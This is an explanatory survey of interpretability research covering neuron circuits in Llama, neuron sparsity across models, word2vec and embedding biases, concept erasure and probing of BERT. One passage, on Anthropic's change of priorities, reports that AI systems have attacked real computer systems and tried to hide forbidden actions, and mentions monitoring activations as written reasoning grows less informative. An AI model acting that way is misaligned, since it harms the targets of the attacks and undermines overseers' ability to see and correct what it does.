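RelP computes the gradient on a simplified copy of the model, in which most of the operations that are not weighted sums become constants for the sentence in question. It freezes the attention weights, the step that rescales the residual stream, and the curve in each neuron's gate. With that curve frozen at s, a neuron's activation is a = s · g · u, where g and u are its two weighted sums. Multiplying each sum by its gradient and adding the results gives:

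g · (s · u) + u · (s · g) = 2a

Every MLP layer would therefore double the scores that pass back through it. RelP prevents this by halving the gradient at the multiplication, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. The researchers used the simplified copy only to choose the neurons, and tested the chosen circuits on the original model.

The connections between neurons are harder to cut down to a number that a person can read. Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and needed about 100,000 connections to get faithfulness above 80%. A person could read descriptions of 200 neurons in about half an hour, but nobody could follow a diagram with 100,000 connections.

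### From Dallas to Austin

The same researchers traced how a chat version of the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, and it doesn't write down the middle step. The researchers kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5% of the summed logits of the five most likely next tokens, except for 12 that they excluded by hand, which left 257 neurons.

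They picked 23 of these that had particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: capitals, states, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Researchers at Anthropic had found the same six categories in 2025, in a different model and using a learned dictionary instead of neurons. This makes it less likely that the groups are an accident of one method, although the Llama researchers already knew which categories to look for.

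They then multiplied the activations in each group by a constant between −4 and 4. Scaling any group except "states" could change the model's top answer. When they suppressed the Texas group, for example, the model named the capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

This is good evidence that the model represents Texas as an intermediate step in producing the answer "Austin". It doesn't fully explain the answer, because the 23 neurons are only 9% of those the method found. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

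### Circuits with alternatives

Finding a small circuit that is enough for a behaviour does not show that the model needs it. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) examines an example from Cammarata's essay, in which Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Removing a group of 18 neurons changes the answer to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons has little effect. Yavuz asks how many neurons in such a group are necessary.

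The study tested three smaller models on two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. In 26 of 32 cases, the model then began its answer with the intermediate item. Replacing the activations of random neurons never had this effect.

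Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test all of them. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that made a model prefer "Simba" had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. Across all the questions, the full group reversed the model's preference in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse it alone, so two reports could list entirely different neurons and both be correct.

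Activations from unrelated questions also weakened the right answer considerably, so part of the effect is ordinary disruption. The counts depend on Yavuz's choice of 12 candidates, since the other neurons may include further alternatives.

### Removing weak activations

Tigges and colleagues measured how many neurons a model needs for its predictions in general. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router chooses the blocks of neurons, called experts, that process each token. In each layer, the chosen experts together contain 4,096 neurons. For each token, they kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%.

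That rise is small. A loss of 2.0 would become 2.058, and the typical probability of the correct token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%. Tigges and colleagues conclude that the neurons are already sparse in practice, even without a sparse autoencoder.

The researchers also tested how much of a neuron's function its written description captures. They first ablated the neuron and measured the damage to the model's predictions. Another model then used the description to predict the neuron's strong activations token by token, and the researchers substituted these predicted activations for the real values. This undid 73% of the damage that perfect predictions of those activations would have undone.

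A score of 73% is much better evidence than a match with a few example texts, because it measures effects on the model's output. Most of the neurons also have one dominant role, which helps keep descriptions short. But the test measures the damage from ablating a single neuron. If predictions replaced thousands of neurons at once, the missing 27% could add up, as errors did when researchers combined rules from several layers.

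The 92.2% figure also leaves out the shared expert in each layer, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. When the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai included the shared expert in the calculation, it found that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, compared with 7.8% in the original count. When the group ranked all these neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same rise in loss.

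### Share and count in larger models

In November 2026, inneratom-ai extended the test to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. Six were mixture-of-experts models, and the other 17 were dense, meaning every token passes through all their neurons. The group let each model's loss rise by up to 2.9% and measured how many of the strongest activations each model had to keep.

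In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. However, the total number of neurons grew 36-fold over the same range, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. It rose in the other families too:

| Family | Smallest and largest model, by weights | Increase in weights | Neurons needed per token | Increase in neurons needed |
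|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million, 27 billion | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion, 14 billion | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 billion, 7 billion | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 billion, 8 billion | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The families cover very different size ranges, which partly explains the difference between 20.5 and 1.4. In every family, the count grew more slowly than the number of weights.

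For a person trying to understand a prediction, the number of neurons involved matters more than their share of the model. They would still have to read 286,000 descriptions, even if they could ignore a million other neurons. This count also covers only one token. Earlier tokens influence the prediction through attention, and the model needs neurons for each of them as well.

These counts are probably higher than necessary. The test keeps the neurons with the strongest activations, which are not always the ones that affect the prediction most, so a better selection method could keep fewer. Limiting the rise in loss to a fixed percentage is also stricter for better models. A 2.9% rise is 0.087 for a model with a loss of 3, but only 0.058 for one with a loss of 2. This may explain some of the growth in the count, though it seems unlikely to explain a twentyfold increase.

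### Why 200 and 286,000 can both be right

The circuit for subject-verb agreement only has to preserve the gap between two logits. Suppose the full model gives "have" a logit of 9 and "has" a logit of 5. If the ablated model gives them 2 and −2, the gap is still 4 and faithfulness is perfect, even if "banana" has a logit of 6 and is the top prediction. The loss would rise sharply, because it depends on the probability of the correct token among all possible tokens. Keeping the loss low requires neurons for the topic, the style, the grammar and any relevant facts.

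The two tests also ablate neurons differently. Arora and colleagues' main test replaced activations with averages, which preserved whatever the sentences have in common without adding neurons to the count. The per-token tests set activations to zero, which removes the common part too.

In another of Yavuz's experiments, a small model answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options, and Yavuz selected 12 neurons that affected its choice. Setting their activations to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Replacing the activations with values from other capital questions had almost no effect, because the neurons had nearly the same activations on every question. The neurons therefore matter by the zeroing test, even though the replacement test shows no contribution specific to Paris or Stockholm.

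Arora and colleagues found that neuron activations still gave the smallest circuits when they ablated with zeros, so the kind of ablation is not the whole explanation. The breadth of the task probably matters more. A prediction that drew on 1,000 behaviours, each with its own 200 neurons, would involve 200,000 neurons even though each behaviour had a small circuit. Nobody knows whether predictions divide up so neatly. Running both tests on the same model and the same sentences would at least remove the differences between models.

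### Anthropic's change of priorities

A full account of a large model would have to cover all these behaviours and the connections between them. Anthropic's interpretability team worked towards such an account for years. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026), its main goal was to fully understand neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the year before the update, the team moved towards work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards studying models at other levels of abstraction. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

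Lindsey's first reasons are more about urgent safety needs than the difficulty of decomposition. One is that people may soon learn less from a model's written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, so the team wants better ways to monitor activations directly.

Another reason to explain individual decisions is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its context led to the decision. A partial circuit might be enough to answer this for one decision, even if fully explaining the same tokens would take hundreds of thousands of neurons.

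## What did shared word embeddings turn out to encode?

Years before BERT and GPT-2, researchers were using shared word embeddings to rank web pages, judge the tone of reviews and process CVs. They had to study the trained vectors to learn what the embeddings encoded.

### Coordinates and rotations

Word2vec's training objective depends only on dot products between input and output vectors, and these stay the same if we rotate all the vectors together. So nothing sets its individual coordinates apart from other directions, unlike in AlexNet, which applies a nonlinear function to each number separately.

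Suppose a word has the input vector (1, 2) and a neighbouring word has the output vector (3, 1). Their dot product is 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. Rotating all the vectors by a quarter turn changes these two to (−2, 1) and (−1, 3), and their dot product is still 2 + 3 = 5. The word's first coordinate changes from 1 to −2, but every prediction stays the same. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (2019) therefore treats the choice of axes as arbitrary. Each training run also produces a random orientation, as *Word Embeddings* (2020) explains, so the 17th number in one set of vectors is unrelated to the 17th in another.

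Researchers therefore rely on quantities that survive rotation, mainly the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (length of v × length of w)

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The training objective doesn't completely determine the cosines between word vectors, because it depends only on the dot products between input and output vectors. If we double the first coordinate of every input vector and halve it in every output vector, those dot products stay the same. But the input vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1), with a cosine of 0.71, become (2, 0) and (2, 1), with a cosine of 0.89. How similar two words appear can therefore depend on details of the training procedure as well as on the text.

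### A compressed table of co-occurrences

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which dot products word2vec aims for when it uses negative sampling. Take a word w and a possible neighbour c. Let A be the number of times they occur together, B the number expected by chance, and k the number of random words drawn for each real pair. If x is their dot product and σ the S-shaped curve, their part of the training objective is:

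A · log σ(x) + k · B · log σ(−x)

The first term favours a high x and the second a low one. They balance when eˣ = A/(kB), so the best dot product is:

x = log(A/B) − log k

Since 1990, language researchers had used log(A/B), called pointwise mutual information (PMI), to measure how strongly two words are associated. Suppose a text contains a million pairs of neighbouring words, with "plumber" in 1,000 of them and "pipe" in 2,000. By chance, the two words would occur together 1,000 × 2,000 / 1,000,000 = 2 times. If they occur together 40 times, their PMI is ln(40/2), or about 3.0. With k = 5, training pushes the dot product of their vectors towards 3.0 − ln 5, or about 1.4.

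Word2vec therefore compresses a table of PMI values, with a row for each word and a column for each neighbour. In Levy and Goldberg's experiment on Wikipedia, the table had 189,533 rows and as many columns, or about 36 billion cells. Their derivation assumes the vectors are long enough to reproduce every cell, which real ones aren't. With k = 5, training missed the best possible value of the objective by 39.3% when each vector had 100 numbers, and by 7.1% when it had 1,000. Training weights errors on frequent pairs more heavily, so the vectors tend to reproduce rare pairs less accurately. *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form* (2019) later derived the same table without assuming long vectors.

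Levy and Goldberg also used the table directly, after subtracting log k and replacing negative values with zero. Its rows matched human judgements of word similarity about as well as word2vec did. On a mixed set of analogies, the best version of the table scored 65.5% and the best word2vec vectors 61.9%, but on purely grammatical analogies word2vec scored 62.7% and the table 46.6%.

Much of what word2vec encoded could thus be obtained by counting how often words occur together. Each cell of the co-occurrence table is easy to read because its row and column are both words. Compression replaces the named columns with a few hundred unnamed coordinates, so researchers had to look for meaning in directions in the vector space instead.

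### What the analogy test measures

The best-known evidence for meaningful directions is the sum king − man + woman, which is supposed to give "queen". Some invented vectors show how it works:

- man: (2, 1)
- woman: (1, 2)
- king: (5, 4)
- queen: (4, 5)

Subtracting "man" from "king" gives (3, 3), and adding "woman" gives (4, 5), which is "queen". The step from a male word to the female one is always (−1, 1), and the step from an ordinary person to a royal one is always (3, 3). Sex and royalty are each represented by a direction that combines both coordinates.

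Real vectors never fit this exactly, so the program picks the word with the highest cosine to the result. It also excludes the three words in the question from the possible answers. Linzen (2016) removed this exclusion in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*. In 93% of cases, the nearest word was the one the sum started from, so king − man + woman would typically give "king". In another 5%, it was the added word, here "woman". Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, found that allowing the question's own words as answers reduced the accuracy of Google's vectors from 74% to 21%.

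Excluding those words can make the directions look more consistent than they are. If "bananas" is the nearest word to "banana", a program that ignores the rest of the question still gets the plural right. Linzen found that choosing the nearest neighbour solved 70% of the plural questions, and that moving in the opposite direction solved 45%. Reversing the questions also changed the results, though consistent directions should work equally well both ways. Accuracy was 69% from US cities to their states but only 17% from states to cities, probably because many cities share a state.

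But the directions do contribute something. Across all 14 kinds of question, the full method scored about 60%, compared with about 24% for the nearest neighbour. Levy and Goldberg, in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations* (2014), showed that the method is equivalent to looking for a word that resembles "king" and "woman" but not "man". That is a reasonable way to find "queen", even if the four words don't form a neat parallelogram.

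*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) presents a later theory of how such patterns can arise from co-occurrence. It assumes that each word has a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female, which determine how often words occur together. This is enough to produce the analogies. It also explains an earlier observation that analogies persist when researchers remove all the word pairs for a relation, such as king–queen and man–woman, from the text, because the relation is also present in how these words occur with the rest of the vocabulary.

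### Several senses in one vector

A word's single vector has to cover all its meanings. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, proposed that this vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors its separate senses would have had. (This is a Princeton group, not the Arora group that studied circuits in Llama.) For a word with two senses, it comes to:

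v ≈ (f₁ · v₁ + f₂ · v₂) / (f₁ + f₂)

Here v₁ and v₂ are the vectors of the senses, and f₁ and f₂ are how often each sense occurs. If "tie" meant clothing in 60% of its uses and a drawn match in 40%, its vector would be about 0.6 times the clothing vector plus 0.4 times the sports vector. The researchers derived this from a simplified model of text, in which the topic drifts slowly and words are more likely to appear if their vectors point in a similar direction to the topic's.

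To test it, they made artificial ambiguous words by replacing every occurrence of two unrelated words with one new token, then training a vector for that token. With ten such tokens, the trained vectors had an average cosine of about 0.9 with the predicted sums. When they merged about 90% of the vocabulary this way, the cosine was still above 0.7.

Finding the senses of a real word is harder, because a vector can be split into a sum in infinitely many ways. Arora, Li and colleagues looked for one dictionary of about 2,000 directions that could rebuild every word's vector using at most five per word. These limits force words about the same topic to share directions. Sparse autoencoders apply the same idea to a network's activations.

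Of the five directions for "spring", one was close to "flower" and "lilies", one to "brakes" and "suspension", and one to "creek" and "brook". The directions for "tie" included ones for clothing, sports scores and electrical wires, and a mistaken one for opera singers. The limit of five was a compromise, since a higher limit often added directions that did not correspond to any sense of the word.

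In another test, the program had to pick out the true senses of 200 ambiguous words, choosing four from a list of 20 candidates for each word. About 65% of its choices were correct, and it found 75% of the true senses, similar to the performance of graduate students who were not native English speakers. Word vectors therefore had parts that people could name, although these were directions shared among many words rather than single coordinates.

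### Grammar

Word vectors also contain grammatical information. Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding?*, trained linear classifiers to predict a word's grammatical properties from its vector alone, a method now known as probing. The study covered Basque, English, French, German, Hungarian, Polish and Swedish. In one comparison, a classifier using skip-gram vectors identified the correct part of speech for 94.4% of words. Other classifiers predicted case, gender, number and tense, depending on the language.

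Köhn compared each score with a lower one, from always guessing the most common class, and an upper one, from giving each word its own most common class. The upper score is the best possible without context, since "put" alone could be present or past. The better vectors came close to it on every task. A linear classifier assigns each class a single region with flat boundaries, so nouns, for example, largely occupy one region of the space. Using only ten numbers per word lowered the average accuracy of skip-gram vectors by about 23 percentage points.

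### Stereotypes

Word embeddings learned social associations from their training text, along with grammar and word senses. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied these associations in Google's word vectors in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*. They took ten pairs of words, such as she–he and daughter–son, and subtracted the male word's vector from the female word's. One direction, which they called the gender direction, accounted for most of the variation among these differences.

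"Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" (2016) compared occupations along the line from "he" to "she" in word vectors trained on Google News articles. The most female included "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist", and the most male included "maestro", "skipper" and "philosopher". These positions correlated at 0.51 with US raters' judgements of how stereotyped each occupation is. They also correlated at 0.81 with the same occupations' positions in GloVe vectors trained on web pages, so the pattern was not specific to Google News.

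Bolukbasi and colleagues also had a program generate 150 pairs that matched she–he. At least half of the raters judged 29 of the pairs (19%) stereotyped, such as nurse–surgeon, and 72 appropriate, such as queen–king.

The analogy in the paper's title is weaker evidence, because the usual program could not have returned "computer programmer" for the woman as well. When Nissim and colleagues removed that restriction, it returned exactly this answer. They still agree that embeddings contain human biases, and object only to using analogies to measure them.

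*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) used a test that doesn't depend on analogies. It adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words into paired categories, by replacing response times with cosines between word vectors. One version uses eight female names, eight male names, eight family words and eight career words. It measures whether the female names are closer to the family words, and the male names to the career words, than would be likely if the 16 names were split at random into two groups of eight. There are 12,870 such splits, so a strong result is unlikely to be due to chance.

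*Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019) lists ten such tests in the original set. In these tests, the vectors reproduced known human biases, from harmless attitudes toward flowers and insects to prejudices about race and gender. The gender association of an occupation also correlated with the actual share of women in it. The vectors had therefore encoded facts about society along with prejudices, and the training objective does not distinguish between the two.

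### Removing the gender direction

If gender is a direction, removing it from a word such as "nurse" is simple. With g as the gender direction, scaled to length 1, the new vector is:

w − (w · g) g

Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the gender component from the vector of every word that is not gendered by definition, then scaled the vectors back to length 1. They also adjusted pairs such as grandmother–grandfather so that each neutral word was equally close to both. The share of stereotyped pairs fell from 19% to 6%, while accuracy on a standard analogy test stayed at 57.0%.

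Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether the gender information was gone. They took the 1,000 words most strongly gendered before the change, leaving out words like "mother", and had a program sort the new vectors into two clusters without labels. The clusters still matched the original gender of 92.5% of the words. They also trained a nonlinear classifier to predict gender on 1,000 words and tested it on 4,000 others, where guessing would score 50%.

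Gonen and Goldberg ran the same tests on a method from Zhao and colleagues (2018), which trains GloVe to put gender into one coordinate that users can then drop.

| Test | Google's vectors | Gender direction removed | Ordinary GloVe | Gender coordinate dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match original gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier predicts original gender | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
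| Correlation of a profession's original bias with its number of male neighbours | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

In the last row, a "male" neighbour is a nearby word that had a male association in the original vectors. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The names also kept their association with family and career words in the test from Caliskan and colleagues.

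So little changed because the components removed were small. Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" have a cosine of 0.50, and each has a component of 0.3 along the gender direction. Removing those components subtracts 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 from their dot product, and scaling the vectors back to length 1 brings the cosine to about 0.45. Most occupations changed even less, since Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average component of only 0.08.

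Bolukbasi and colleagues had noticed this "indirect bias". In the original vectors, "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67% of its similarity to "softball" to gender. After the change, "receptionist" was no longer among the occupations closest to "softball". Gonen and Goldberg's results suggest that such improvements were uncommon.

Some of the gender associations the classifier recovered are part of the words' meanings rather than prejudices. The most female words in the test included "breastfeeding" and "bra", and vectors that didn't link these words to women would leave out part of what the words mean. The hidden association is more of a problem for words like "receptionist", because a program that screens CVs could learn to favour one group of words over another without using the gender direction.

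The gender direction is thus a way to measure an association that also exists elsewhere in the embeddings. Similarly, when researchers find and delete a direction for any other concept, a measurement of zero along that direction does not show that the representation has lost the concept.

### Erasing concepts from language models

Researchers now also apply this stricter standard to language models. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tries to erase concepts such as gender or race from the representations of networks including BERT and GPT-2, then trains new classifiers on the edited representations. For a set of short biographies, for example, it trains one classifier to predict the person's gender and another to predict which of 28 professions the person has. Good erasure should make the first classifier fail without making the second less accurate, and the study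 varies the strength of the erasure to measure the trade-off between these goals.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) removes more than one direction and keeps only a chosen number of dimensions. Gender became steadily harder to recover as that number fell. But in GloVe vectors and other representations, the discarded dimensions can also hold information that users want.

In *MANCE*, Avitan and Goldberg (2026) tried to limit this damage with a method that changes a representation in small steps. Each step makes a concept harder for a classifier to detect, and is restricted to the kinds of variation found in representations of natural inputs. They tested the method in 119 settings, including 13 language models, and their best version outperformed earlier methods of nonlinear erasure. They describe a difficulty that also affected word vectors, which is that a representation encodes many concepts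 correlated with the one to be erased. If most nurses in a set of biographies are women, information about who is a nurse is also information about gender, so no method can remove all the information about gender while keeping all the information about who is a nurse.

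## How can one tell what a pre-trained network encodes, and whether it uses it?

To study a network such as BERT, researchers have to run it on text and examine its activations. A network encodes a property, such as whether a noun is plural, if someone can recover that property from its activations. It uses the property if changing that information in the activations would change its output. Encoding is much easier to test, and people have often taken it as evidence of use.

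### Training a probe

The standard test is the one Köhn applied to word vectors in 2015. A researcher who wants to know whether layer 7 of BERT encodes parts of speech would take these steps:

1. Freeze the network, so that none of its weights can change.
2. Run it on sentences in which people have marked each word as a noun, a verb and so on, and record layer 7's activations for each word.
3. Train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the mark from the activations.
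4. Test the probe on new sentences and compare its score with a baseline.

The simplest probe is linear. It computes one weighted sum of the activations for each part of speech and converts the sums into probabilities. The network's weights must be frozen while the probe is trained. Otherwise, training could change the activations to suit the probe, and the score would measure an altered network.

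A baseline is necessary because much of the information is present before the network's layers process the text. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, report that 89% of part-of-speech labels were already correct at layer 0, which holds the fixed vectors that BERT looks up for each word or word piece. The figure is this high because most words are nearly always the same part of speech. If a probe scored 97% on the same texts at layer 7, BERT's layers could account for only eight of those points.

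### The order of information in BERT

Tenney and colleagues probed BERT for eight kinds of linguistic information. Each probe received only the activations of the words it had to label. To decide whether "she" refers to "the minister", for example, a probe received only the activations for those two phrases. Any information it used about the rest of the sentence had to be in those activations already.

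The researchers located each kind of information in two ways. The first gives the probe a weighted average of all the layers:

h = γ · (s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + … + s_L·h_L)

Here h₀ to h_L are a word's activations in layers 0 to L, γ is a scaling factor, and the weights s add up to 1. Training fits the weights and the probe together, and the sum of ℓ · s_ℓ gives the average layer the probe relies on.

The second way trains a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last. If Δ_ℓ is the improvement in score from adding layer ℓ, the expected layer is:

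Σ ℓ · Δ_ℓ / Σ Δ_ℓ

Suppose the score is 80 at layer 0, 88 with layer 1 and 90 with layer 2, and then stays the same. The expected layer is (1 × 8 + 2 × 2) / 10 = 1.2.

The tasks came in roughly the same order on both measures, with parts of speech first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. Older language software ran a separate program for each of these steps in a similar order, which explains the paper's title.

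The measures placed the tasks at different layers. In the 24-layer BERT, most of the improvement came in layers 1 to 7, but the weights were largest in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues explain that a probe can guess many easy cases from shallow clues in the early layers, while difficult cases need later ones. The evidence therefore supports the order of the tasks better than any claim that BERT handles a task at one layer. For some tasks about meaning, the information was spread over nearly the whole network.

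The order also holds only on average. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked Toronto", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place. They changed the label to an organisation, the team, only after identifying Toronto as the thing being smoked, a step that usually comes later.

### Finding whole parse trees

A parse tree links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* illustrates this with "The chef who went to the store was out of food". "Store" is next to "was" but four links away from it in the tree. "Chef" is six words away from "was" but only one link away, because the chef, not the store, was out of food.

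Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether activations reflect these tree distances for all pairs of words at once. Their probe is a matrix B, a set of weighted sums that converts a word's activations h into a new list of numbers, Bh. It defines a squared distance between words i and j:

d(i, j)² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))

In other words, subtract one word's activations from the other's, apply B, square the resulting numbers and add them up. Training chooses B so that this total is as close as possible to the number of links between the words. For each sentence of n words, it minimises:

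(1/n²) · Σ |links(i, j) − d(i, j)²|

Squared distances can match a tree exactly if every link is at right angles to all the others. Suppose B places "was" at (0, 0, 0, 0), "chef" at (1, 0, 0, 0), "went" at (1, 1, 0, 0), "to" at (1, 1, 1, 0) and "store" at (1, 1, 1, 1). The squared distance from "was" to "chef" is 1 and from "was" to "store" is 4, which equals the number of links between each pair.

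To draw a tree, Hewitt and Manning connected all the words of a sentence with the set of links that had the smallest total distance. A second probe predicted each word's depth in the tree from the squared length of Bh, which identifies the word at the top. They compared the results with trees that people had drawn for newspaper sentences:

| Representation | Links recovered | Correlation with tree distances | Top word found |
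|---|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9% | 0.58 | 2.9% |
| ELMo, word vectors only | 26.8% | 0.44 | 54.3% |
| ELMo word vectors plus an untrained layer | 59.8% | 0.73 | 64.4% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 0.83 | 86.5% |
| BERT, smaller version, layer 7 | 79.8% | 0.85 | 88.0% |
| BERT, larger version, layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 | 89.4% |

The untrained layer is the most informative baseline, because it mixes information from different words without having learned anything about language. The probe recovered 22.7 percentage points more links from BERT's layer 15 than from this baseline. BERT's pre-training included no parse trees, so this is good evidence that learning to predict words led it to represent grammar. The trees also took few dimensions to represent. Accuracy stopped improving once Bh had 64 or 128 numbers, while each layer of the larger BERT has 1,024 for each word.

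The score depends on how researchers train the probe. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) compared the structural probe with an ordinary parser that had the same parameters. The parser scored 11.1 points higher at recovering links in English, but the structural probe did better on the correlation with tree distances. A probe meant to detect grammar can also get help from meaning, such as the association between "chef" and "food". *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) therefore tested probes on grammatical sentences full of nonsense words, like those in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". The probes did worse on these than on normal text.

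Researchers still use the method on newer models. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) fits a separate probe at each point in the residual stream and measures how well that probe recovers each of 42 grammatical relations.

### Could the probe have learned the task itself?

A probe learns from labelled examples, so a high score might reflect what the probe learned in step 3 more than what the network learned in pre-training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk with tasks that no network could have learned beforehand. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 parts of speech in their data as its label, and the word kept that label in every sentence. For example, "cat" might get label 17 and "green" label 4.

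A probe can learn this control task only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The researchers define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. They tested several probes on the first layer of ELMo:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
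| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network gained a tenth of a point on the real task and more than 21 points on the random one. Its high score on parts of speech is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo, because the probe could have memorised much of the answer, though a high control score does not prove that it did. Dropout, the most popular way to limit such probes, did not reliably help, but reducing the hidden layer to ten neurons did.

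Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first layer (26.0) than on the second (31.4). Word identity may simply be easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how much effort the probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. In their setup, one person has the activations and the correct labels, a second has only the activations, and the first has to send the labels in as few bits as possible. Neither has a trained probe at the start, so with 45 possible labels, each label in the first block takes log₂ 45, or about 5.5, bits. Both people then train the same probe on that block. Each label in the next block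 takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gave to the correct label. They retrain after each block.

Suppose 4,000 labels are divided into blocks of 1,000, 1,000 and 2,000. Encoding the first block takes 5,492 bits. If the probe typically gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 in the second block and 0.9 in the third, these take 1,000 and 304 bits, for a total of 6,796. With a probe that learns more slowly and gives probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, the total is 10,814 bits. The two probes might be equally accurate after enough training, but the shorter code shows that the labels were easier for the first probe to learn from the activations.

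Voita and Titov applied this measure to Hewitt and Liang's tasks. Random labels needed much longer codes than parts of speech, even where the accuracies were close. The results also depended less on the design of the probe. This is an advantage over selectivity, which changed a great deal with the size of the probe's hidden layer.

### How much information can a layer add?

Pimentel and colleagues (2020) raised a more basic objection in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. A network computes its activations R from a sentence S. Whatever the activations reveal about a set of labels T, the sentence therefore reveals at least as much:

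I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. BERT can lose but not add information about grammar as it processes a sentence. If it loses nothing, each layer contains exactly as much information about the parse tree as the raw text does, and so does an encrypted copy of the text. On this view, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can build, because a weaker one only underestimates the information present.

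The inequality is correct, but it does not account for how hard the information is to extract. An encrypted sentence is useless to a reader without the key, and parse trees are similarly hard to read from a list of letters. A linear probe measures what one set of weighted sums can recover, which is relevant because the next layer of a transformer also begins with weighted sums. It is therefore sensible to state the kind of probe along with the result. Almost any representation that preserves the words "contains information about parts of speech", so it is more informative to report that a linear probe can recover parts of speech from layer 7, which others can check.

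### Explanations from untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard software found spots in its brain whose signals appeared to predict the emotional situations. The software had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar results in research on neural networks. Its first example is a copy of BERT with entirely random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, many of the network's activations correlated, at the usual 5% threshold, with whether the review was favourable. A probe also predicted this better than chance.

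A standard correction for multiple tests removes the correlations in that example, but the probe's success is harder to dismiss, because even a random network gives different words different activations. If "dreadful" always produces roughly the same pattern, a probe can learn to associate that pattern with bad reviews.

The paper therefore compares each trained network with many random ones of the same design. If B is the number of random networks, the probability value is:

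p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, the lowest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01. The researchers ran this test on three tasks.

For film reviews, probes on every layer of the real BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer's result was distinguishable from those of the random networks. Beating chance was therefore poor evidence that BERT represents sentiment. BERT may still represent it, because the probes used only 1,000 sentences and the average of each sentence's activations, and BERT's advantage grew in the later layers.

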